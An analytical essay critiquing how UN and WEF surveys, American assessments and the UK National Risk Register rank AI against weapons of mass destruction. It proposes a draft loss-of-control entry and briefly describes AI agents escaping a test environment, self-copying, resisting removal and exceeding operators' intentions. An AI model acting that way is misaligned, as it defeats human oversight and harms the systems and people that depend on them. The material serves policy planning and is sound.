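AI and weapons could tie exactly in importance and still differ greatly in likelihood and severity. Suppose respondents gave weapons an average of 5.0 for likelihood and 6.2 for severity, and gave AI the reverse. Both products would be 31.0, although respondents would have rated weapons as less likely but more severe. The UN's online edition has separate fields for likelihood and severity, and those ratings are better than the product for comparing AI with weapons.

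Another, more basic objection to multiplying such ratings is that a scale from 1 to 7 is ordinal. Its numbers show the order of the ratings but not the distance between them. Multiplication treats a severity of 6 as twice as bad as a severity of 3, when the questionnaire establishes only that it is worse.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can give the same score to risks with very different expected death tolls. If a severity of 4 means a million deaths and each further step means ten times as many, a severity of 6 means 100 million. If a likelihood of 4 means a 50 per cent chance and a likelihood of 6 means an 85 per cent chance, a risk rated 6 for likelihood and 4 for severity has an expected toll of 850,000 deaths. A risk rated 4 for likelihood and 6 for severity also scores 24, but its expected toll is 50 million, nearly sixty times as high.

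The choice of starting number can also change the order. Compare two risks with these average ratings:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Product on a 1–7 scale | Product on a 0–6 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 4.6 | 6.8 | 31.3 | 20.9 |
| Risk B | 5.2 | 6.0 | 31.2 | 21.0 |

In the last column, each average is one lower because the scale starts at 0. B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either risk. The gap in the example is about the same size as the one between weapons and AI.

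It also matters whether the multiplication comes before or after the averaging. If one respondent gives a risk 7 and 7 while another gives it 1 and 1, multiplying first gives 49 and 1, with an average of 25. Averaging first gives 4 and 4, with a product of 16. In general,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if people who rate a risk as likely also tend to rate it as severe. The UN's account of its method doesn't specify which order it used. Opinion about AI is probably more divided than opinion about nuclear weapons, since some people expect a catastrophe and others see mostly hype. Multiplying first would reward AI for that division.

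The UN's method can reasonably be defended as a rough way to sort risks into high, middle and low, though not as a way to tell whether the risk ranked 16th is really above the one ranked 17th. The problems above matter mainly for close results. Climate change inaction scored 37.2 and a space-based event 23.4, and no reasonable relabelling is likely to reverse their order. Multiplying likelihood by severity is also easy to explain, and it stops a risk from reaching the top through only one of the two.

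The UN also asked respondents to pick the five risks that most deserved action by multilateral institutions. It gave five points to a first choice, four to a second and so on. This measures priority directly, without multiplication, though the points are as arbitrary as the 1 to 7 scale.

### A misleading first place for AI

AI did come first on one of the UN's measures. Asked when each risk would start to do significant harm, 42 per cent of respondents chose the next one to seven years for AI, a larger share than for any other risk. The UN described AI as the risk "most likely to occur" in that period, and IISD, a sustainable development research institute, repeated that description.

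The percentages don't support that description. About 84 per cent of respondents said that misinformation was already doing significant harm. Few of them can have expected it to stop in 2025, but because they had chosen the present, their answers did not count towards the total for the next seven years. AI ranked first among risks that people thought were about to begin. The result shows that many respondents expected trouble from AI soon, but not that they thought it more likely than misinformation or war.

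### How AI became a "Global Vulnerability"

The UN also asked how well multilateral institutions could deal with each risk. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, the institutions' ability to identify the risk before it became a significant threat, reduce its likelihood, and mitigate its effects. The preparedness score is the average of the three ratings. AI scored 4.1 and weapons of mass destruction 4.2, against an average of 4.3 for all 28 risks.

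| | Identify | Reduce | Mitigate | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The individual scores for AI and weapons differ more than the averages because averaging nearly cancels two differences. Respondents thought institutions were better at spotting dangers from weapons than from AI, which makes sense after decades of inspections and treaties. But they thought institutions would cope worse with the consequences of weapons than with those of AI.

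The UN used both importance and preparedness to compile a list of 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", which it describes as very important and least prepared for. The list includes AI but not weapons. AI ranked 17th out of 28 for importance, so "very important" somewhat overstates its ranking.

The UN presents the list as a shaded area on a chart of importance against unpreparedness. It gives no numerical cut-off and describes the vulnerabilities only as "a product of" the two scores. One way to test this is to subtract each preparedness score from 8, which reverses the 1 to 7 scale, and multiply the result by importance. The UN doesn't say it used this formula, but it is a natural reading of the description.

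| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Importance × (8 − preparedness) | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 | 3.9 | 126.3 | No |
| New pandemic | 32.1 | 4.2 | 122.0 | Yes |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 | 120.9 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | 120.6 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | 120.1 | Yes |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.3 | 119.5 | Yes |
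| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 | 118.2 | No |

This formula is consistent with leaving out weapons of mass destruction, which score just below the lowest risk on the list, but not with leaving out war and non-state actors (a category that includes terrorist and criminal groups). Leaving out non-state actors is hard to justify by any formula that ranks risks higher for high importance and low preparedness, because they have the same importance score as technology-driven power concentration, which is on the list, and a lower preparedness score.

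The UN groups ten of the 11 vulnerabilities into environmental, societal and technological clusters, and this may have influenced which risks it counted as vulnerabilities. War and weapons belong to its political category, and misinformation is the only vulnerability from that category. However, the clusters don't fully explain the choice, because non-state actors were left out even though they belong to the societal category, alongside pandemics and biorisks.

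The preparedness scores are also less precise than the importance scores. Each respondent rated only five risks, drawn at random, so each risk received about 200 ratings (1,111 × 5 / 28 = 198). If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, again an assumption, the margin of error for a gap between two risks would be about 0.3 points, while the gap between AI and weapons was about 0.1. If weapons had scored 4.1, the formula would have given them 121.3 and put them above AI. Government officials should therefore read little into the fact that AI is classed as a Global Vulnerability and nuclear weapons are not.

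The survey results were more than a year old when the UN released them in July 2025. The UN has committed to publishing a second edition by December 2026. Asking the same questions again would show whether AI's position has changed by more than the margin of error.

### One survey, three orders

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses survey answers collected between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The Forum recruits respondents from its own network and had 1,302 after removing duplicates and very short responses. Of these, 38 per cent came from business, 24 per cent from academia and 10 per cent from government.

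Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey first chose, from a list of 33 risks, the one they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They then rated the severity of all 33 from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The Forum ranked the risks by their average ratings. The list includes "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards".

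| Question | AI | Weapons or hazards | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest cause of a global crisis in 2026 | 4% (8th) | 1% | AI |
| Severity over two years | 30th | 28th | Weapons |
| Severity over ten years | 5th | 20th | AI |

No other risk on the Forum's list climbs as far as AI between the two-year and ten-year rankings. A campaigner could therefore quote the first to play down AI or the second to raise the alarm, and either would accurately report the views of the same respondents.

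AI came eighth as a likely cause of a crisis in 2026 but 30th for severity over the next two years. The different counting methods may explain the gap. In the first ranking each respondent had one vote, so a small group with strong views could lift a risk up the list. AI received 4 per cent of the 1,302 votes, or about 50. An even split among the 33 risks would have given each about 3 per cent. The severity ranking uses average scores, which also reflect the views of respondents who consider AI a minor problem for now. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's dangers as still distant or treat them as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

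Limiting each respondent to one choice also reduces the count for weapons, because related risks compete for the same vote. About 13 people chose weapons, while 14 per cent of respondents chose armed conflict between states. Someone who feared that a war would turn nuclear could reasonably have chosen armed conflict. The UN survey does not have this problem because its respondents rated each risk separately.

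The two surveys also asked about severity differently. The UN asked how bad a risk would be if it occurred. The Forum asked for the "likely impact (severity)" over a period, which respondents could read as including the chance of the risk occurring. The results suggest that many did. Weapons and related hazards rank one place above shortages of skilled workers over two years. Hardly anyone can believe that a nuclear or biological attack would do only slightly more harm than a labour shortage, but many might think such an attack unlikely before 2028. The Forum's ranking therefore probably mixes likelihood and impact in unknown proportions. Its weapons heading also includes hazards, so it is broader than weapons of mass destruction.

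AI was sixth in the ten-year ranking in both the 2024 and 2025 editions and fifth in 2026, so its position has been stable. Short-term opinion changes faster. For example, geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and trade restrictions, rose from ninth to first in the two-year ranking between the 2025 and 2026 editions. AI entered the top ten causes of an immediate crisis for the first time in 2026, but so few respondents chose it that a small change in the sample could remove it.

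### What the general public fears

The UN and the Forum mostly consult people with a professional interest in global affairs. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* reports how the American public sees the six hazards that Congress named in 2022, and complements RAND's expert assessment of the same hazards. Its category for AI, "harms from artificial intelligence", could include anything from a lost job to extinction, while nuclear war is a single kind of event. Respondents who consider harm from AI more likely than nuclear war may do so only because the AI category is broader.

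The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* describes a survey with a similar list that left out supervolcanoes. More Americans chose nuclear war as the most concerning threat to humanity than chose AI, climate change, a pandemic or an asteroid.

A fixed list also prompts people to think of risks they might not have named otherwise. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 1,500 British adults an open question, which required them to name the risks themselves. This is a better way to find out what people already worry about, though a list is better for comparing two named dangers.

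Two fears about AI ranked above biological warfare in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears in 2026. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the fear that AI will harm the political process came third and the fear that it will hurt the economy came seventh. Kishor Alo (2026), a Bangladeshi magazine, gives the figures as 51.9% and 49.7%, compared with 48.2% for biological warfare. Corrupt officials came first with 61.1%.

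The researchers asked about fear, and a person can reasonably be more afraid of a probable harm to politics than of an improbable plague. The question about AI and politics was also new that year, so its place in the top ten doesn't show that fear had grown. Forty-six per cent of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. Marketplace's correspondent David Brancaccio pointed out that the data can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether optimists are more likely to use it.

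Brancaccio also described the list of fears as a kind of priority list for anyone who wants to improve the world. It would be a poor one, because a ranking of fears doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce each problem or whether anyone knows how.

### The case for perception surveys, and against

The UN defends its survey on political grounds, arguing that perceptions "directly influence what actions can be taken", show what people value and determine support for policies. A government that wants a treaty on AI needs other governments to agree, and a survey with 83 official respondents gives some idea of how AI compares with climate change or debt as a concern. Surveys are also cheap to repeat, and an organisation can track changes in opinion by asking the same questions each time. The UN's respondents came from 136 countries, a wider range than most panels of specialists can offer.

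Some evidence suggests that the public judges familiar risks well. Friedman (2014) compared Americans' beliefs about how many people various risks kill with the actual figures, and found a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, those beliefs explained relatively little of the variation in which policies people wanted. People's views about the status of the victims and the proper role of government mattered more. This weakens the UN's argument, because it suggests that a government can't infer support for a policy from how large people think the risk is, and would do better to ask them about the policy.

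Friedman's result is also hard to extend to AI or nuclear war. People can learn about familiar causes of death from the news, statistics and their own families. No one has seen a nuclear war between major powers or a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, so people can't use experience to correct their estimates of these risks.

The main objection to these surveys is that respondents may lack the expertise to make the comparison. Comparing AI with biological weapons well requires some knowledge of both machine learning and pathogens, and few people know much about both. The UN's "risk experts" include specialists in banking and political risk, who may know no more about either subject than any other well-read person. Averaging many answers cancels out some individual mistakes, but not the ones people share because they rely on the same headlines. Christopher Bader, one of the Chapman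 researchers, thought the recent conflict with Iran might explain why fear of American involvement in a world war rose from sixth to second in 2026.

Defenders of these surveys can answer that specialists have no past AI catastrophes to learn from either, and that someone who has spent a career on a danger may overrate it. Both points are reasonable grounds for treating specialists' forecasts with caution too, but they don't make a banker's rating of nerve agents informative. The political defence is stronger because it doesn't depend on the respondents being right. If officials in many countries believe that AI matters less than pollution, negotiators have to deal with that belief, whatever the true size of the two risks.

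Better questions would remove some of the other weaknesses. In 2019 GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, published a survey in which Americans gave the likelihood of 15 global risks as a percentage and rated their impact separately. The average likelihood was 56 per cent for a failure to address climate change and 55 per cent for a failure of regional or global governance, but respondents rated the impact of the governance failure higher, at 2.46 against 2.25. Unlike a rating of 5 out of 7, a probability of 55 per cent has a definite meaning, and researchers can later check it against events. The impact rating is still ordinal, so multiplying likelihood by impact would require a definite measure of harm, such as a number of deaths.

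## Scoring scenarios on one scale: national risk registers

Unlike the survey respondents, British officials tie their scores to stated probabilities and to measures such as the number of deaths, and they score described events instead of headings like "weapons of mass destruction". Their National Risk Register, published in July 2026, has 95 entries. Officials scored CBRN attacks and a nuclear strike launched through a misunderstanding, but not AI, although every edition since 2023 has discussed it.

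### How British officials score a risk

For each risk, a government department first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. In the UK Government's guide to the 2026 register, the pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. The river flooding scenario assumes that a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

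The department then estimates the scenario's likelihood and impact, and outside specialists challenge the result. The older description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, lists ten groups of these specialists, including one for CBRN and one for cyber attacks, but none for AI.

Officials score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a risk can reach 5 without killing many people. In 2026 the impact score for water infrastructure failure rose to 5 because new analysis showed much worse effects on essential services, and the risk now has the same scores as a new pandemic.

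Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* shows roughly how large these steps are. Three new cyber attack scenarios score 3 (moderate) for impact, which the magazine reports as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. If each step multiplies deaths by about five, the top score begins at roughly 1,000 deaths. It has no upper limit, so an attack that killed 2,000 people and a war that killed 20 million would both score 5.

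The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance of the scenario happening at least once within a set period, so three attacks in that period count the same as one. There are five bands: under 0.2 per cent, 0.2–1 per cent, 1–5 per cent, 5–25 per cent and over 25 per cent. Each boundary is five times the one below it.

The percentages are safer to quote than their verbal labels, which differ between sources. The guide describes a likelihood of 5–25 per cent as "High", while Infosecurity Magazine calls the same band "highly unlikely". Both labels make some sense, since a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe is alarmingly high, even though it probably won't happen.

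### What the unequal periods do

Because assessors look two years ahead for malicious risks and five for the rest, two risks in the same likelihood band can have quite different chances of happening in any one year. If the chance stays constant, a probability p over n years converts as follows:

Yearly chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Ten-year chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(10/n)

| | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
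|---|---|---|
| 1% over two years (malicious) | 0.50% | 4.9% |
| 1% over five years (other risks) | 0.20% | 2.0% |

An attack scored at 1 per cent is thus about two and a half times as likely in a given year as an accident with the same score. Each band on the scale is five times the one below, so this difference is more than half a band. An attack and an accident in neighbouring bands could be equally likely in a given year.

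The difference in time periods does little harm to emergency planning, where planners decide whether to prepare for an event at all, but it matters a good deal to anyone using the register to compare a terrorist attack with a natural pandemic. Converting the likelihoods to the same period helps, but this assumes a constant yearly chance, and the government chose the shorter period for malicious threats because they don't stay constant.

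### Where the weapons stand

The guide prints the matrix with entry numbers only. These are the positions of the weapons entries, with two others for comparison:

| Entry | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 7: CBRN attack | 5, catastrophic | Probably under 0.2% |
| 8: CBRN attack | 2, limited | 5–25% |
| 9: CBRN attack | 4, significant | 1–5% |
| 65: Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 4, significant | 1–5% |
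| 11: Cyber attacks on infrastructure | 3, moderate | 5–25% |
| 56: Pandemic | 5, catastrophic | 5–25% |

Older names for the CBRN entries no longer match their numbers. In April 2026, Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the emergency planning partnership for one English county, listed entries 7, 8 and 9 as smaller-, medium- and larger-scale attacks. If those names still applied, the July matrix would show the smaller-scale attack as catastrophic and the medium-scale one as limited. The government has evidently rearranged the entries, so anyone quoting them should check which attack a number now refers to.

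Each CBRN entry may also combine several events. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, from before the rearrangement, describes its position as an average of several scenarios, including toxic chemicals released in an enclosed space, contaminated food or water, a biological agent, and radioactive material spread in the open. An average is reasonable for equipping fire crews, but it is a poor basis for comparing AI with biological weapons because a contagious agent could be far worse than the average and a poisoned food supply far milder.

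Past attacks allow a rough check on entry 8. Britain has had two small CBRN attacks in about twenty years, both on former Russian agents. Alexander Litvinenko died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006. In 2018 attackers used the nerve agent Novichok on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The attack also injured his daughter and later led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Two attacks in twenty years suggest a yearly chance of about 10 per cent, or 19 per cent over two years, which is within the 5–25 per cent band. This estimate is somewhat high because the twenty years begin with an attack, and it assumes that the poisonings resemble the scenario in entry 8. Entry 7 cannot be checked this way because Britain has never had a large-scale CBRN attack.

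The catastrophic CBRN entry seems to be rated less likely than before. The Record reported that the 2023 edition gave a larger-scale attack a 1–5 per cent chance. If entry 7 is the same kind of attack, officials have cut their estimate of its likelihood at least fivefold. But they may only have divided the scenarios differently, which would change the averages even if the threat stayed the same.

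Entry 65 covers much less than nuclear war. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, which describes the same risk in an earlier edition, defines miscalculation as one state misreading another's intentions and launching a nuclear strike in response. This excludes a deliberate first strike, and the 2026 title also excludes a strike on a British ally. The impact score measures harm to the UK and its interests, so deaths in the countries at war count only as far as they affect Britain. These limits explain why the entry is in the same cell as heatwaves and three kinds of flooding.

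The guide gives no assessment period for this entry. If the period is five years, a chance of 1–5 per cent becomes about 2–10 per cent over ten years. If it is two years, the ten-year chance is about 5–23 per cent.

A footnote in the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* also mentions a scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK itself. The government withholds even the conventional attack's position on the matrix, so the public register does not show how British officials rate the nuclear danger most people would have in mind when comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

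### AI in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, but it was not among that edition's 89 scored risks. The government described it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running challenge rather than an emergency, and mentioned harmful misinformation and lost economic competitiveness. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) quotes Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complaining that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. Three years later Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented Parliament with the 2026 edition, which still gave AI no score.

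The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published in January, was the first edition to draw on a process that reassesses risks more regularly, and it again treated AI as a chronic risk. In July, the government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which includes AI among 26 risks in seven themes, such as biosecurity and geopolitics. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, so the analysis gives no AI score that can be placed on the register's matrix.

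According to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, chronic risks do harm both directly and by making acute risks more likely or more serious. Climate change, for example, makes storms worse. Departments updating the register must now provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks interact with the emergencies they score. According to the 2026 guide, AI can make cyber attacks faster and more efficient by automating their launch, and can lower the barrier to entry.

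A reader of the matrix still can't tell how much of a score is due to AI. If AI quadrupled the two-year likelihood of a cyber attack from 6 to 24 per cent, the entry would stay in the 5–25 per cent band, but a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent would move it into that band.

The 2026 National Risk Register adds seven risks and removes one, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The additions include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the release links to more sophisticated and widespread AI. Another new entry, "Digital resilience failure", draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, which was caused by a faulty software update. The register therefore already includes an accidental computer emergency, but none of the new entries covers an AI system escaping control.

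China's 2025 national emergency plan names AI security, along with epidemics and cyber attacks, among the emergencies that the state must prepare for. The plan's list doesn't score likelihood or impact, so including AI is not evidence that Beijing considers it as dangerous as an epidemic.

### The debate over a scored AI scenario

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, answering as a Cabinet Office minister, did not say yes or no (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He replied that the government kept all entries under review and that the 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis already covered AI.

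Jarvis also disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI Risk Register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. It covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. The department has evidently found loss of control definite enough to record, but he gave no scores and did not describe the scenarios, so it is unclear whether the department uses the same bands as the national register.

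The government's definitions support adding an entry for AI. An acute risk is a discrete event, limited in time, that needs a sudden emergency response. The gradual spread of AI through the economy is a chronic risk, but a system that gets out of its developer's control and disrupts hospitals or banks for two weeks would be an acute event. According to Narayan's (2026) ministerial statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI agents that exceeded their operators' intentions in the summer of 2026 did so over hours or days. The lack of a full-scale precedent is not a good reason to leave AI out, because officials score a nationwide power failure and a large CBRN attack, and Britain has never had either.

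An AI entry would also make a department set out who has to do what. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Officials would face two of the other gaps as soon as they wrote the response part of the entry: there is no compulsory incident reporting, and there are no powers to restrict or halt a system's deployment.

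There is a good case against giving AI a separate entry. The government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without power needs the same generators whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI system caused the outage. If digital failure, power cuts and cyber attacks are already on the matrix, an AI entry could count the same damage again and add little to the plans.

AI also affects many risks at once. A single cell would have to represent an AI-assisted biological attack, a flood of false information during an election and loss of control all together, or represent only one of them and leave readers to assume it was the whole AI risk. Treating AI as a chronic risk at least prompts every department to consider it.

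Choosing a number for likelihood is also difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a government answer in the House of Lords, Lloyd of Effra (2025) acknowledged considerable debate and uncertainty about AI that would match or exceed human abilities, but insisted that the possibility be taken seriously. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that the institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it remained "highly uncertain". If a risk register gave a likelihood band, journalists and campaigners would quote it without that qualification.

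The argument about shared consequences is the strongest of these, and it depends on whether loss of control would need a response that the existing entries don't already call for. It probably would, because engineers can fix a faulty update by restoring the old version, but an AI system that copies itself to other computers might resist removal, and responders would have to find every copy before they could safely reconnect anything. That supports adding one narrow entry for a sudden loss of control and keeping AI as a chronic risk for everything else. Uncertainty about the likelihood is a weaker objection, because the register can show a range. Infosecurity Magazine gives the likelihood of digital failure as 1 per cent to over 25 per cent, and its impact as moderate to catastrophic.

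### A draft entry for loss of control

The table follows the fields of the register's existing entries. The scenario is an invented example.

| Field | Draft | Can officials fill it in now? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI agents leave a company's test environment, copy themselves to outside servers and disrupt British data centres and payment systems for two weeks | Yes, but they must justify it as the worst plausible version |
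| Period | Two years or five | Unclear under the present rule |
| Likelihood | One of the five bands | No |
| Impact | A score based on the seven dimensions | Partly, by analogy with digital failure |
| Key assumptions | Clean backups survive, and the developer and hosting companies cooperate | Yes |
| Response | Find the copies, cut off their computing power and confirm that none remains | Only in outline |
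| Recovery | Rebuild systems from backups and decide when to reconnect them | Partly |

The scenario is deliberately far milder than human extinction. Assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes, and even people who think extinction from AI is quite possible this century may consider it highly unlikely within five years. A low score for the entry would therefore be little evidence that the danger the signatories of the 2023 statement had in mind is small.

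No person intends the harm, which points to estimating its likelihood over five years, but the reason for the two-year rule, that threats change quickly, applies to AI as much as to terrorists. Narayan cites AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. Nobody can sensibly estimate a likelihood across a 4,000-fold change, so two years is the better choice.

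Officials have some expert opinion on likelihood, but it concerns events other than the scenario they need to score. A 2023 paper by the Government Office for Science could not rule out an existential threat from future AI, and City AM's *No10* reports that the office's experts considered one "highly unlikely". That phrase came with no percentage or time period. In a 2026 study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their estimates covered the whole world, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Officials could put their own scenario to a similar panel, whose members would rate it anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. This would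 still produce only opinion, but it would be about the scenario being scored.

Impact is easier to score, at least for the economy and essential services, because the 2024 outage is a useful guide. Officials can also model the effect on human welfare, which depends on the hospitals and emergency services that lose their systems. The effect on international order is harder to judge. Another government might blame Britain for an attack that began on a British server, and no past outage shows what would follow.

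The most serious gap in an AI entry is in the response field. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examined the idea of an AI "kill switch" in 2026. It concluded that the term was still a metaphor rather than proven engineering, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. Scientists don't yet know whether anyone can safely shut down AI systems already in use, or what evidence would show that the safeguards work. In a CBRN entry, the same field can list mass decontamination and specialist medical treatment, which responders know how to provide.

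### How cells become headlines

The Record's report on the 2023 edition described a larger-scale CBRN attack and a failure of the national electricity network as "equally catastrophic", and added that a cyber attack could cause the power failure. This fairly describes the matrix, but readers could easily conclude that the government rated cyber attacks as highly as chemical weapons. Cyber attacks on infrastructure had their own entry that year, with a moderate impact, two steps lower. The power failure scored 5 because of its consequences, regardless of cause. The top band is also open-ended, so two risks in it are not necessarily equal in impact.

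AlterNet placed "nuclear miscalculation" and the rise of AI among the gravest threats in the 2023 register, although the register scored only the first and merely mentioned AI. CSO Online's *UK calls artificial intelligence a "chronic risk" to its national security* (2023) opens by saying that Britain had "officially classed" AI as a security threat, which is closer to what the government did. The article also explains what "chronic" means and points out that the register lacked a detailed assessment of AI.

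IBTimes UK repeated the mistake in July 2026 with the headline *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*, which makes AI the attacker. The article itself correctly reports that AI could help criminals and hostile states to attack. The Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, made a subtler mistake in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), which calls a pandemic and water failure "the most severe risks". They are the most likely of the risks with a catastrophic impact, but at least four other entries, including a CBRN attack, have the same impact score.

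### Objections to risk matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. In the other pairs, both risks fall in the same cell, or in cells whose order doesn't reliably match the order of the risks.

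British bands can illustrate both problems. Suppose an impact of 4 covers 200 to 1,000 deaths. A risk with that impact and a likelihood of 1–5 per cent could have an expected toll anywhere from 2 deaths (1 per cent of 200) to 50 (5 per cent of 1,000). Two risks can also end up in the wrong order. A risk with a 5.5 per cent chance of killing 210 people falls in the 5–25 per cent band and has an expected toll of about 12, while one with a 4.5 per cent chance of killing 900 people falls in the 1–5 per cent band and has an expected toll of about 40.

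Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when likelier risks tend to be milder. They can then be "worse than useless", because following them can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Weapons and AI may well fit this pattern, with small attacks and failures fairly common and the worst outcomes very rare. The top impact band adds to the problem because it has no upper limit. A 0.1 per cent chance of 10 million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 deaths means 150. Both events score 5 for impact, so the second appears much more serious because its likelihood is three bands higher.

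Emergency planners can read likelihood and impact separately, which is a fair defence of the British matrix. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. But Cox's criticism applies fully to anyone who uses the cells to rank AI against weapons or to divide up a budget. To support those uses, officials would have to publish a probability and a range of deaths for each scenario.

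In 2021 a House of Lords committee took evidence from 85 expert witnesses and found British risk assessment "deficient at assessing and addressing future threats and hazards", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Poor Cyber Risk Planning Could "Wreak Havoc"*. One member, the astronomer Martin Rees, said he worried about engineered viruses over the coming decades. The register looks only two years ahead for attacks, so it cannot cover a risk on that timescale.

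The government responded in part. According to the Cabinet Office (2023), it carried out the most substantial review of the assessment since the assessment began, with outside challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering, and took the Lords' findings into account. It also declassified more information than ever before. Most of the detail that lets outsiders check the scores dates from that declassification.

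A second Lords committee was still complaining in November 2026 that plans too often deal with one emergency at a time and neglect crises that trigger each other, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. This is a particular weakness for AI. If AI makes cyber attacks, fraud and disinformation all more likely at the same time, the three entries may each rise a little, while the chance of facing all three in one week rises much more. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance in a given week. If they are independent, the chance of all three together is 0.1 per cent. If one AI-assisted campaign has a 5 per cent chance of causing all three, the combined chance is at least 5 per cent, but the separate scores do not show the difference.

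## Comparing in words: American assessments and the International AI Safety Report

Four other prominent documents discuss AI alongside weapons without scoring them on a common scale, so readers have to judge the comparison from the wording. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) advised the State Department on AI alone. The other two are the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by Bengio and colleagues.

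| Document | Who asked for it | Who wrote it | Method | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Congress, through the Department of Homeland Security | 19 authors at RAND | Review of published, unclassified research | 30 years |
| Harris and colleagues | The State Department | Three authors at Gladstone AI, a small private firm | More than 200 interviews, with the authors' own analysis | None fixed |
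| ODNI | Congress, every year | The US intelligence agencies | Analysts' judgement, partly from secret sources | Mainly the coming year |
| Bengio and colleagues | Governments, after the Bletchley summit | More than 100 experts | Review of published research | The present, with a look ahead to 2030 |

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

Congress allowed an assessment without numbers. Willis and colleagues describe their task under the 2022 Act as estimating likelihood and consequences only "where reasonably feasible and credible". They worked at a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security, and state that their results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion.

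The Act's six hazards include threats from the "use and development of emerging technologies". The RAND team narrowed this category to AI and moved synthetic biology to the chapter on pandemics. If an AI system helped someone design a virus, the virus would therefore fall under pandemics and the system's help under AI.

Besides global catastrophic and existential risk, the Act defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. The disruption can be to the economy, national morale or the work of government, so an event can qualify without killing many people. Willis and colleagues similarly considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and reduced human capability, such as the loss of health or of control over one's surroundings. These broader measures affect the comparison with weapons, because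 an AI failure that paralysed governments for years would seem minor beside a nuclear strike on one city if only deaths were counted.

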